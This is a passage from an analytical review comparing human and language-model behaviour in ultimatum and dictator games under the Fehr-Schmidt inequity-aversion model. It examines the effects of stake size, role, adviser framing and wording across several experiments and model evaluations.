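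Refusals changed more abruptly. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games* (2015), a summary of the experiment, reports that responders refused more than a quarter of the offers at 2,000 rupees and only one of 24 at 20,000. Each responder answered a single offer, so the data limit each person's α but don't give their acceptance threshold. Someone who accepts 12.1 per cent of the pie has an α of at most 0.16. In the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, 70 per cent have an α of 0.5 or more, so about 17 of the 24 should have refused an offer of that size. Noise of a fixed size can't explain the difference, because it would make refusals of such low offers more common at high stakes. Envy, as the function measures it, seems to have been weaker when a year's income was at stake. But with only 24 responders, a 95 per cent interval for the refusal rate runs from almost zero to 21 per cent.

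Slonim and Roth had found a milder version of the same effect in Slovakia, with pies worth 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 hours of wages. Their subjects played ten rounds with changing partners. The stake made no detectable difference in the first round, but over all ten the refusal rate for offers below half fell from 26 to 16 to 14 per cent as the stake rose. For offers of 40 to 44.5 per cent it fell from 24 to 12.5 to 5 per cent. Refusing an offer in that range implies an α of at least 2, but most people accept such offers, and some of the refusals at low stakes may have been mistakes that people took more care to avoid when more money was involved. Proposers in the higher-stake sessions lowered their offers as they gained experience. Slonim and Roth attribute this to proposers learning that responders refused less often, which is a change in beliefs.

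*Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (Cameron, 1995) tested stakes of up to three times participants' monthly spending in Indonesia. Responders were just as willing to refuse a given percentage at higher stakes, and proposers became slightly less selfish.

None of these experiments gives a threshold at each stake. Novakova and Flegr (2013), in *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, do give one, but for imaginary money. They asked 524 biology students in Prague what they would offer and the least they would accept, with pies from 20 to 200,000 Czech crowns (about $1 to $10,000). The last column converts the mean threshold to α:

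| Pie (crowns) | Mean dictator gift | Mean ultimatum offer | Mean minimum acceptable offer | α at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28.3% | 45.8% | 41.9% | 2.59 |
| 200 | 27.9% | 43.4% | 37.9% | 1.57 |
| 2,000 | 24.7% | 40.0% | 34.7% | 1.13 |
| 20,000 | 23.6% | 38.7% | 33.4% | 1.01 |
| 200,000 | 23.3% | 37.2% | 30.1% | 0.76 |

A drop of 12 percentage points in the threshold cuts α by 71 per cent, mainly because the formula for α is so steep when the threshold is near half. The thresholds fell by little more than one percentage point for each doubling of the stake at first, and by less at higher stakes. Even with a stake of $10,000, the average student claimed to require 30 per cent.

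Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 comparisons from 21 papers, with 3,233 participants, all playing for real money. They measured the effect of larger stakes in standard deviations, where a positive number means that people offered a smaller share of a larger pie. The effect on ultimatum offers was 0.02 (95 per cent interval −0.10 to 0.14) and hardly changed with larger differences in stake. The effect on dictator gifts was 0.14 (95 per cent interval 0.02 to 0.27) and grew with the difference in stake. Using a regression, they estimate an effect of 0.44 on dictator gifts for a hundredfold increase. They think people want to keep a larger share of a large pie in both games, but don't try to in the ultimatum game because they fear the other player will refuse.

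The meta-analysis covers only offers, so it doesn't contradict the falling refusals in India and Slovakia. Larney and colleagues also warn that many samples were small. One study had 21 people in each high-stake condition. Few experiments used stakes above $100. They calculate an effect of 0.27 for the Indian study, with an interval that includes zero, although a regression on all 458 of its offers shows a clear decline. A fall in human offers at higher stakes is therefore a weak benchmark for language models.

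### Ten models at five stakes

Polachek and colleagues gave the Indian instructions to ten language models and added a pie of 200,000 rupees. Each model played as ultimatum proposer and as dictator, with a stated initial wealth of either 0 or 493 rupees, the average that some of the Indian participants had earned beforehand. The researchers asked for 150 answers in each of these 20 conditions at the models' default temperatures. They kept the passage recommending the lowest possible offer. The table gives the mean ultimatum offer at each stake, and the last column averages the dictator gifts over the five stakes:

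| Proposer | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | Dictator gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in India | 24.2% | 17.4% | 14.4% | 12.1% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7% | 44.3% | 42.6% | 41.8% | 48.2% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8% | 34.6% | 36.6% | 36.9% | 34.0% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.5% | 38.9% | 38.7% | 28.1% | 10.1% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.8% | 37.0% | 7.8% | 13.5% | 12.9% | 3% |
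| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3% | 2.8% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 35.0% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 35.5% | 37.3% | 28.1% | 37.4% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 16.7% | 18.2% | 32.1% | 25.3% | 20.1% | 49% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.9% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7% |

The rows labeled GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 probably describe GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, because the version identifiers in the paper's appendix belong to those two models.

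Only the first five models offered more as ultimatum proposers than they gave as dictators, apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo at the highest stake. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five fail to understand the strategic side of the game. The results are also hard to reconcile with any value of β. GPT-4 gave almost exactly half as a dictator, which requires a β of at least 0.5, yet offered 17 to 32 per cent in the ultimatum game, which requires a β of at most 0.5. The recommendation in the instructions doesn't explain the lower ultimatum offers, because a model that took it to mean that responders accept anything should offer the same amount as it gives as a dictator.

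Gemini 1.5 Pro is the only model whose offers fell as a percentage of the pie at every step. In rupees, it offered about 1, 3, 6 and 20 on the first four pies. These are close to the smallest offers possible, and a proposer who always offered one rupee would show a similar percentage decline. Polachek and colleagues interpret the decline as evidence that the model weighs the size of the stake, but the evidence is weak.

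Some of the average offers come from unusual distributions. Kimi K1.5 offered 19 per cent on average at 2,000 rupees, but it may never have offered anything near that. The spread of its offers is exactly what one would expect if it offered half in 38 per cent of its answers and one rupee in the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered 40 per cent in all 300 answers at 2,000 rupees and 30 per cent in all 300 at 20,000.

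Regression slopes can mislead for the same reason. In the Indian experiment, people's offers fell by about 4.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the pie. Opus's offers under the original wording had a similar slope, a fall of 4.4 points, but they rose from 23 to 37 per cent before dropping to 8 per cent. No group of people in these experiments showed that pattern.

The dictator gifts are the better test of scale invariance because they don't depend on beliefs about refusal. GPT-5.1 gave 46, 39, 13, 27 and 47 per cent as the pie grew. Neither fixed noise nor rounding to whole rupees explains the dip in the middle. Fixed noise would move gifts steadily towards nothing or half as stakes rose, and whole-rupee steps are negligible on a pie of 2,000. Sonnet gave exactly half at three of the stakes and exactly 20 per cent at 2,000 rupees. Only a β of 0.5 allows both, and at that value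 every gift up to half is equally good, so the function doesn't predict which of them the model will choose.

### Initial wealth and the reminder to be human

The function predicts that the 493 rupees the proposer earned earlier will not affect whether the responder accepts an offer of up to half. The proposer keeps that money either way, so it cancels out when the responder compares accepting with refusing. Consistent with this, Andersen and colleagues found no significant effect of earlier earnings.

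Nine of the ten models offered less when the prompt gave them wealth. Offers fell by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 and 9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but only 1 or 2 for DeepSeek-R1, Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One possible explanation is that the models take more risk with money in reserve. However, one of DeepSeek-R1's published reasoning traces gives the proposer's wealth as a reason to offer 10 rupees rather than less, because a proposer with 493 rupees might not care much about another 20.

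Polachek and colleagues also ran the ultimatum game with the sentence "Respond as if you are human" added just before the request for a number. Their original prompt already opened with a similar instruction, so the comparison measures the effect of repeating it. Its estimated effects on the offer, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Change |
|---|---|
| Kimi K1.5 | +30.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +20.7 |
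| GPT-4 | +15.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +7.7 |
| GPT-4o | +5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −6.7 |

Kimi's and Opus's offers changed more when one sentence was repeated than people's offers did when the stake rose a thousandfold. The repetition did not bring the models' offers closer to those of people who had read the same instructions. Opus already offered about 19 per cent on average, the same as the Indian participants, and the extra sentence raised this to about 39 per cent. That is close to the average in ordinary ultimatum experiments, which suggests that the model defaulted to a general estimate of what people offer. Sonnet's offers became uniform, at 30 per cent in all 1,500 answers.

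### What a stake means without payment

A larger stake affects people because refusing it, or giving part of it away, costs them more. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, compared real and hypothetical money online. With £1 to divide, the 1,195 participants gave similar amounts whether or not the money was real. In a further experiment with 308 people and £5 to divide, those playing for real money became more selfish, while those playing for hypothetical money did not.

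The Prague students responded to imaginary stakes, so stakes can affect play without payment. But the students knew what 200,000 crowns would buy and could imagine losing it. They may also have been less sure than the researchers that the money was imaginary. When Brañas-Garza and colleagues tested whether people understood the word "hypothetical", only about 30 per cent realised that they would not be paid.

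A language model has no use for the money at any stake, although Polachek and colleagues promise payment "in cash, in private" in their prompt. If its offers change with the size of the pie, it may have learned from human writing that people treat large sums differently, or it may be reacting to the numeral. An experimenter could separate these explanations by stating the same sum in another unit. A pie of 2,000 rupees is also 200,000 paise, and a model that responds to the value of the money should offer the same share of both. In the dictator game, GPT-5.1 gave 13 per cent of 2,000 rupees and 47 per cent of 200,000 rupees, so the result of this test would be easy to interpret.

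An offer share that stays the same as the stake changes is also ambiguous. The Fehr-Schmidt function predicts exactly this pattern, and Larney and colleagues found roughly the same in people's ultimatum offers. Polachek and colleagues instead describe DeepSeek-R1's steady low offers as a lack of sensitivity to the cost of rejection. The pattern could equally come from a remembered percentage. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces include the claims that proposers usually offer 30 to 40 per cent and that responders often refuse less than 20, followed by a calculation of those shares for a 20-rupee pie. A model that always did this would show perfect scale invariance without taking anyone's payoff into account. The absence of a pot-size effect in Cook and colleagues' dictator game is ambiguous for the same reason. Araujo and Uhlig found that the effect of the stake depended on who was playing.

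An irregular response to stake size is more informative, because it counts against a stable α and β whatever the explanation. It also means that if someone lets Opus bargain for them, an opening offer of 37 per cent in a small deal does not predict what it will offer in a deal ten times the size.

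## Changing roles: proposer, responder and adviser

A player can look selfish in one role of the ultimatum game and fair in the other and still fit the Fehr-Schmidt function, because refusals depend on α, while offers depend on β and on what the proposer expects the responder to accept. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it would accept $1 out of $100 as a responder but gave away $50 as a dictator in all 100 runs. An α of about 0.01 and a β of at least 0.5 fit both results.

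This also means that ultimatum data alone can't show whether the same α and β fit a player as both proposer and responder. An experimenter has to measure β in another game and see whether it predicts the player's ultimatum offers. For α, they can check whether the refusal threshold stays the same when only the identity of the players changes.

### The same people in every role

Blanco and colleagues ran the first kind of test in 2005 with 72 students, none of them economists. Each student played every role in four games with about £20 at stake: the ultimatum game, the modified dictator game, a two-player public-good game and a prisoner's dilemma in which the players moved in turn. In the public-good game, each player had £10, and every pound contributed paid both players 70 pence. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players earned £14 if they cooperated and £10 if they defected. If only one defected,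 that player earned £17 and the other earned £7. The students did not learn each other's choices until the end, when the experimenters paid them for one game picked at random.

Blanco and colleagues estimated α from refusals in the ultimatum game and β from the modified dictator game for the 61 people with usable answers. This gave them the joint distribution of the two parameters, which Fehr and Schmidt had only been able to assume. α and β were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.03, rather than positively correlated as Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. α was smaller than β in 23 of the 61 people, which Fehr and Schmidt had ruled out.

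β also failed to predict ultimatum offers. Anyone with a β above 0.5 should offer half, whatever they expect the responder to do. Of the 33 people with a β that high, 18 did so. So did 11 of the 26 with a lower β, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. (Two people offered more than half, and Blanco and colleagues left them out.) Moving the cut-off anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 did not help.

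The minimum people would accept themselves was a better predictor of their offers, with a correlation of 0.40. Blanco and colleagues explain this by a consensus effect, the tendency to expect others to behave as one would. Someone who would refuse £7 out of £20 expects others to refuse it too, and so offers more. Guilt inferred from these offers would appear to rise with envy, even though the separate measure of guilt shows no such link.

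### How the function can fit a group and fail its members

The function did much better when Blanco and colleagues ignored who had made which choice and only counted people. In both the public-good game and the second move of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is ahead pays 30 pence for each pound of lead removed, so the cut-off is a β of 0.3. For the first move, the cut-off is an α of 0.52, provided that players know how many others have a β above 0.3. The last column gives the overlap one would expect if the parameters had nothing to do with the decision:

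| Decision | People predicted to make it | People who made it | People in both groups | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | 33 | 29 | 18 | 16 |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | 20 | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| Cooperate as first mover | 30 | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| Cooperate as second mover, after cooperation | 41 | 23 | 19 | 15 |

An experimenter who measured the parameters in one sample and ran the other games with a second sample would see only the first two columns of numbers. In each of the first three rows, the two numbers are close enough to pass a statistical test, but they mostly describe different people. In the ultimatum game, 15 people with a high β offered less than half and 11 with a low β offered half, so the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

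The last row shows the opposite. The function predicts far too many cooperators, but it does help predict which people cooperated. Nearly half of those with a β above 0.3 did, compared with a fifth of the others.

Blanco and colleagues think the function captures different motives in different games. A dislike of inequality may drive the dictator's choice, while the wish to return good or bad treatment matters more in games where the other player can respond. If those motives are only weakly related within each person, a parameter measured in one game won't carry over to another. They also cite the economist Colin Camerer's suggestion that dictators look after recipients who can't look after themselves, whereas proposers leave responders to protect their own interests.

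Each person made most of these decisions only once, so careless mistakes must have weakened the correlations. But people who cooperated as second movers also made higher ultimatum offers, with a correlation of 0.49, so the choices were far from random. Twenty people were consistent across four choices. Nine of them offered half, cooperated as first mover, cooperated as second mover and contributed at least half to the public good, while the other eleven did none of these. Their consistency doesn't fit the function well, because people who cooperate as first movers should have a low α and these nine did not.

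A single fit to everyone's choices hides all of this. Blanco and colleagues' pooled estimates were 0.91 for α and 0.38 for β, close to the averages that Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. They compare these with an earlier study of seven bargaining games by Goeree and Holt, who let β, the guilt parameter, differ by role and estimated it at 0.66 for proposers and 0.12 for responders. The pooled 0.38 is near the midpoint of those two values, so it doesn't describe either role well.

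A language model is more like one of the 61 people than like the whole group, so the function's success with human averages gives little reason to expect that parameters estimated from a model playing one role will hold when it plays the other.

### Six models in both seats

Araujo and Uhlig have the most detailed data on models in both roles. They tested six models with stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was a person or another AI. As a proposer, the model named the amounts to keep and to give, and as a responder, it named the lowest share it would accept. GPT-5 mini was the only commercial model, and the other five ran on an ordinary notebook computer.

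The table averages over the stakes and players. The last column applies the formula for α to each average threshold:

| Model | Mean offer | Mean minimum acceptable share | α at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (32 billion) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
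| Mistral (7 billion) | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

Each α here is calculated from a model's average threshold, not by averaging separate values of α. The formula is so steep near half that lowering Mistral's average threshold by one percentage point would cut its α from 7.1 to 5.3. The problem is worse for the smaller Llama, whose α of 1.3 describes neither of the situations it was tested in. Its threshold was exactly half whenever it answered for a person, and no value of α corresponds to that threshold. When it played for itself against another AI, its threshold was below a quarter.

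The thresholds are also the better test of whether a preference is stable, because they don't depend on a forecast of what anyone else will do. If α were fixed, a model would demand the same share at every stake and against every opponent. The larger Llama fails this test. For each tenfold increase in the pie, its threshold rose by about 17 percentage points when it played for itself against another AI, but fell slightly in the other three situations. When only one of the players was a person, the published regression coefficients are what the model would have produced by demanding the equivalent of $1 every time.

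DeepSeek's mean offer of 33 per cent is just as unrepresentative. It offered people about half at every stake, whether it played for itself or advised someone. When it advised a person facing an AI, it recommended 10 per cent. The stake made much difference only when DeepSeek played for itself against an AI, where its offers fell from around half of $10 to a few per cent of $10,000.

### Playing for itself or advising a person

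The larger Llama changed the most between playing and advising. In a regression that held the stake and the opponent constant, its offers were about 72 percentage points lower when it advised a person than when it played for itself. With $10 to divide against another AI, its estimated offer was 92 per cent as a player and 20 per cent as an adviser. DeepSeek's offers were 13 points lower when it advised, GPT-5 mini's were 10 points lower, and the smaller Llama's were 5 points lower. Gemma and Mistral hardly changed. Cook and colleagues' dictators also gave different amounts as players and advisers.

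A model that gives away its own imaginary money but protects a user's may still be consistent, because its own money is worth nothing to it and an adviser is supposed to serve the person asking. But the parameters estimated from one kind of prompt would then be useless for predicting offers under the other. A company that built a bargaining agent on the larger Llama could get nearly opposite opening offers, depending on whether its prompt described the money as the model's or the customer's.

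Part of the difference may come from the wording. In Araujo and Uhlig's prompts, the person asking for advice as a proposer says they need help with "an economic problem", a phrase that could lead a model to give the textbook answer of offering as little as possible. The prompts in which the model plays for itself don't contain that phrase, so the experiment can't show how much of the 72-point drop is due to the change of role.

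The players also determine whether a larger pie raises or lowers the offer. Adding up the coefficients in Araujo and Uhlig's most detailed regression gives the following changes, in percentage points, for each tenfold increase in the pie:

| Model | For itself, against an AI | For itself, against a person | Advising, against an AI | Advising, against a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | −1 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
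| Gemma 3 | −15 | +6 | +29 | +3 |
| DeepSeek | −16 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Larger Llama | +5 | −27 | −3 | +11 |
| Mistral | −3 | −7 | −5 | −5 |
| Smaller Llama | −12 | +1 | −50 | −15 |

The smaller Llama's −50 can't apply to all four stakes, because even an offer of the whole stake would fall to zero after two steps. The figure must come from incomplete data, since Araujo and Uhlig discarded answers that were unfinished or didn't add up.

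Araujo and Uhlig say that models generally move closer to selfish play as the stakes rise. Offers fell in 14 of these 24 cases, but only Mistral's fell in all four situations. Different expectations about people and AIs could explain some of the changes, since a proposer might predict that people become less willing to refuse as the sums grow. This explanation works less well for Gemma, whose offers to an AI fell as the stake rose when it played for itself but increased steeply when it advised. The responder was an AI in both cases, so Gemma's predictions should have been similar.

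### Offers above a model's own threshold

All six models offered more on average than they demanded as responders. The gap was 7 points for GPT-5 mini and 34 for the larger Llama. This gap is not clear evidence of generosity, because the two averages don't cover exactly the same mix of situations. For example, the smaller Llama gave 1,200 usable offers but only 597 usable thresholds.

Even with matching data, the gap would measure generosity only if the proposer expected the responder to share its threshold. If a model were certain that it faced an exact copy of itself with a threshold of 10 per cent, then under the Fehr-Schmidt function it would offer 10 per cent if its β were below 0.5 and half if its β were above 0.5. An offer of half would then be good evidence of guilt. But the prompts describe the responder only as a person or "another artificial intelligence model", and a selfish proposer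 who is unsure of the responder's threshold may offer well above its own. A gap is also normal in people, who offer about 40 per cent, while the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed has an average threshold of 22 per cent.

DeepSeek's answers suggest that at least one model doesn't use its own acceptance threshold to predict what an AI would accept. As an adviser, it recommended offering an AI 10 per cent. As an AI responding to a person, it demanded a share that fell from about 27 per cent at $10 to about 13 per cent at $10,000, so it would have refused a 10 per cent offer at every stake.

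Araujo and Uhlig predicted the lowest offer a responder would accept, using the model's own average threshold when the responder was an AI and 25 per cent when it was a person. They used these predictions to calculate how much of the largest obtainable payoff each proposer gave up. When playing for themselves against an AI, the larger Llama gave up 96 per cent and GPT-5 mini about 8 per cent. GPT-5 mini also gave up 96 per cent when it advised a person facing an AI, but this time because its offers were too low. Most of them must have fallen just below the average threshold, which was less than 1 per cent, so the calculation counted them as refused. On this measure, an offer that is a few cents too low is the same kind of loss as giving almost everything away.

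No amount of guilt can explain offers above half. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig called this behaviour an altruistic mode and suggested that training models to be helpful might have gone too far. In the abstract of the revised version, they instead say that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk", and that this reasoning is puzzling to a human observer. The new interpretation fits the models' explanations. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give an AI $9, to maximise the chance of getting something.

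The risk of refusal can justify some offers above half, but only if the proposer has extreme beliefs about what the responder will accept. A proposer who cares only about money should prefer giving $9 out of $10 to giving $5 only if the responder is less than a fifth as likely to accept $5 as $9. Such a proposer should never offer the whole pie, because it would get nothing even if the responder accepted. Yet the larger Llama's offers to another AI were close to the whole pie. Avoiding refusal could explain these offers only if the model's choices gave weight to agreement itself, apart from the money. The choices may also have followed no coherent aim.

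An experimenter could test whether a model makes generous offers to avoid rejection or out of guilt, meaning an aversion to getting more than the responder, by telling it that the responder will accept anything from 10 per cent up. Offers made only to avoid rejection should then drop to 10 per cent. If the model still offered half, guilt would be a reasonable explanation. If it still offered 90 per cent, the inequity-aversion function could not describe its behaviour.

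### Models and people compared by role

Whether a model seems more or less fair than people also depends on the role. Wang and colleagues compared four models with people. Three gave more than people did as dictators, and all except DeepSeek-V3 would accept less as responders, but only Qwen2.5-7B offered more as an ultimatum proposer.

Wang and colleagues then assigned the models a gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation. This significantly changed 52 per cent of the results for responders, the highest share for any role they tested, compared with 36 per cent overall. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. They gave 17 open models personality descriptions at five levels of selfishness and compared the models with 4,166 people who had taken a personality test. Proposers chose between splitting €40 equally and keeping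 €32, and responders accepted or refused an offer of €8.

| | Least selfish | Most selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Models offering an equal split | 91% | 17% |
| People offering an equal split | 90% | 34% |
| Models accepting €8 | 69% | 75% |

The models' acceptance rate reached 92 per cent at the middle level of selfishness, so it did not rise steadily with selfishness. Among people, the rate fell by 76 percentage points from the least to the most selfish group. The personality description explained 37 per cent of the variation in the models' offers but only 4 per cent in their acceptances.

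The two results are compatible because the studies measured responders differently. Refusing €8 out of €40 requires an α above one-third, so Ferraz and colleagues could detect a change in α only if it crossed that value. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a model could raise its minimum acceptable offer from $1 to $15 out of $100, a large change, and still accept 20 per cent.

The flat acceptance rate could also occur if the models did take on the assigned personality, though Ferraz and colleagues interpret it as a failure to do so. A selfish responder has a reason to take the €8, and a kind one might accept because refusing would cost the proposer €32. In Fehr-Schmidt terms, the descriptions may have changed β a great deal while leaving α low. The models did not reproduce the link between selfishness and spite found in humans.

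The models' stated reasons changed in both roles, even though responders' decisions did not. The share of explanations that mentioned fairness fell from 89 per cent at the least selfish level to 9 per cent at the most selfish. Since a model's explanation can change without its choice changing, the explanation may not describe what produced the choice. This weakens the case for inferring a fear of refusal from the explanations that Araujo and Uhlig collected.

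Ferraz and colleagues also conclude that no model closely resembled people in both roles, but their evidence is inconsistent. They give a small DeepSeek model an average similarity score of 0.89 out of 1 across the two roles in one part of the paper, but say in another that no model scored above 0.73. In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 made even more all-or-nothing choices than the open models did.

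### A common influence on both seats

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for what drives these choices inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They had it play the dictator game as a generous person and as a selfish one. They compared its internal activity in the two cases using sparse autoencoders, which break that activity down into simpler components that are easier to interpret. They combined the components that differed into a single direction, then added it to the model's activity or subtracted it while the model played other games without an assigned personality.

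Adding the direction raised both the model's offers as proposer and the minimum offer it accepted as responder, and subtracting it lowered both. A single internal change can therefore raise the apparent α and β together, which is some evidence that the two roles have something in common.

The direction is better described as a pull towards equal division than as altruism, because a more altruistic responder would accept lower offers. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the components made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely, while others made "zero" and "minimal" more likely. In the dictator game, adding the direction moved gifts towards half. The same pull would make a responder require an offer closer to half.

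The direction might instead make the model name larger numbers in general. To check this, Zhang and colleagues applied it to three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers, and the answers hardly changed. But each puzzle has one correct answer, so the model had less freedom to name a larger number than when choosing an offer.

Offers and thresholds also rose together in Blanco and colleagues' human data, where expectations about other people could explain the link. That explanation is less likely here, because Zhang and colleagues derived the direction from a game in which the other player can't refuse.

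## Wording

Unlike changing a player's role, changing only the wording doesn't alter what the player can do, so under the Fehr-Schmidt function it should not affect any choice. In practice it affects both people and language models, and in some models it moves the offer by nearly half the pie. But several of the prompts that researchers treat as rewordings also change the payoffs or tell the model what to aim for, so an unstable preference isn't the only explanation.

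### Experiments with people

In one of the best-known tests, published in 1994, Hoffman, McCabe, Shachat and Smith described the ultimatum game as a market in which a seller named a price and a buyer decided whether to buy, instead of telling players to divide $10. In some sessions, players earned the seller's role by doing well in a quiz. Offers fell with the market wording and were lowest when sellers had also earned their role. Only the market wording is framing in the strict sense, because the quiz changes how players get their roles. Neither change affects the payoffs.

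Larrick and Blount (1997) reworded the ultimatum game so that one player claims part of a sum and the other then makes a claim too. If the claims add up to more than the sum, both players get nothing, so claiming what is left has the same result as accepting an offer, and claiming more has the same result as rejecting it. With this wording, first movers left more for the other player and second movers accepted smaller shares, so the two descriptions of the same game give different values of α.

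Changing a single label can change how people play. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by Eriksson and others in which responders refused more often when the instructions called refusal "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff". The effect followed people's views of which action was morally right. In another game, players chose between an equal division among three people and an unequal one with a larger total. They chose the larger total more often when it was labeled "more generous" than when the equal division was labeled "more fair".

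Some rewordings have less reliable effects. In two experiments, dictators were more generous when the recipient held some or all of the money at the start and the dictator could take it, but four other experiments did not replicate this.

### What a payoff-only fit does with wording

Capraro and colleagues conclude that people have preferences over how an action is described as well as over its outcome. A simple version of this idea adds one term to the responder's decision. Let r be the value, in money, that a responder places on refusing as the instructions describe it. A responder who thinks that "rejecting" an unfair offer is the right thing to do has a positive r, and one who dislikes "reducing" someone's payoff has a negative r. The minimum acceptable offer, s, then satisfies

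s − α(P − 2s) = r

A researcher who sees only the payoffs still calculates s/(P − 2s), which now equals

α + r/(P − 2s)

Suppose the pie is $10 and the responder's dislike of being behind, α, is 0.5 however the game is worded. If the wording makes refusal worth an extra dollar, the lowest offer the responder accepts rises from $2.50 to $3, and the researcher reports an α of 0.75. If the wording makes refusal worth a dollar less, the lowest accepted offer falls to $2 and the estimate to 0.33.

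With a $100 pie, the same two wordings would give estimates of 0.52 and 0.48. If r is a fixed sum of money, the distortion shrinks as the stake grows, and a researcher who used only one wording could mistake this for an effect of the stake on inequity aversion. Varying both the wording and the stake would separate the two effects.

In the dictator game, a small change in utility can cause a large change in the gift. A dictator with β = 0.45 gets a utility of 5.5 from keeping all $10 and 5 from giving half. If the wording makes an equal split worth an extra 60 cents, the best gift jumps from nothing to $5. A jump in a language model's gifts from near zero to near half may therefore reflect only a slight change in its preferences.

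### Player or adviser

In the first-person dictator prompt that Cook and colleagues used, the model divides a pot with the user, who is the recipient. Their other two prompts describe a game between Player A and Player B, and the model either plays as Player A or advises that player. For small pots, and averaging over prompts with and without a request for reasons, their regressions imply these offers:

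| Model | Adviser | First person | Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4% | 19% | 47% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5% | 28% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2% | 47% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 43% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

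Cook and colleagues attribute the largest differences to the role the model takes on. But the adviser prompt is also the only one of the three that states an objective, reminding the model that "Player A's objective is to get the highest possible number of points". An adviser that recommends giving 2 per cent may be following this instruction, so its answer can't be used to estimate β. Araujo and Uhlig's adviser prompts had a similar problem.

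OLMo 2 and Phi 4 recommended giving more than half despite the reminder. Concern for Player B would be a poor reason for this, because the prompt already specified what Player A wanted. The models may not have accounted for the rule that Player A keeps the whole pot if Player B refuses.

The comparison between the first-person and Player A prompts is fairer, since neither assigns the model any preferences. Mistral Small 3.1 gave 28 percentage points more as Player A, and Maverick gave 18 points less. But the prompts differ in more than grammar, since the recipient is the user in the first-person prompt and a stranger in the Player A prompt. Only the Player A prompt uses the words "bargaining game", which a model could associate with published experiments.

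Cook and colleagues suggest that training to please users makes models generous. If so, models should give the most when the recipient is the user. Five of the ten models gave the user less than they gave Player B, and only three gave the user more.

As a check, Cook and colleagues ran a "pie game", in which Player B chooses which of the two shares to take, so an equal split is best for a selfish player as well as a fair one. All eight models offered about half, and the change of perspective moved their offers by at most about 4 points. So perspective doesn't greatly affect every numerical answer, though an equal split is an easy answer to reach.

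### Whether the currency trade keeps the payoffs the same

Cook and colleagues also used masking to make the dictator game harder to recognise. In one mask, the user has come back from Japan with yen worth P dollars and can offer a discount, p, to a friend or acquaintance who wants to buy them. If the buyer accepts, the user gets (1 − p)P. If the buyer refuses, the user exchanges the yen elsewhere for the full amount. A selfish user should offer no discount, just as a selfish dictator should give nothing.

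The masks are meant to leave the mathematical structure intact. For the person making the offer, the yen sale does so. For the other person, it doesn't:

| | Dictator game | Yen sale |
|---|---|---|
| Divider's money after acceptance | (1 − p)P | (1 − p)P |
| Divider's money after refusal | P | P |
| Other person's money at the start | Nothing | Unstated, but enough to buy the yen |
| Other person's gain after acceptance | pP | pP, compared with buying at the market rate |
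| Divider's lead if p = 0 | P | None, if the buyer began with P in cash |

Suppose a seller has yen worth $1,000 and a buyer has $1,000 in cash. If they trade without a discount, each ends up with $1,000 in assets. With a 30 per cent discount, the seller ends up with $700 and the buyer with $1,300. Because the discount creates inequality, a seller with β = 0.9 should offer no discount, while a dictator with the same β should give half. The same is true if we count only each person's gain from the trade, because a sale at the market rate gives neither an advantage. A fixed, strong dislike of inequality therefore predicts that offers will drop from half in the dictator game to zero in the sale.

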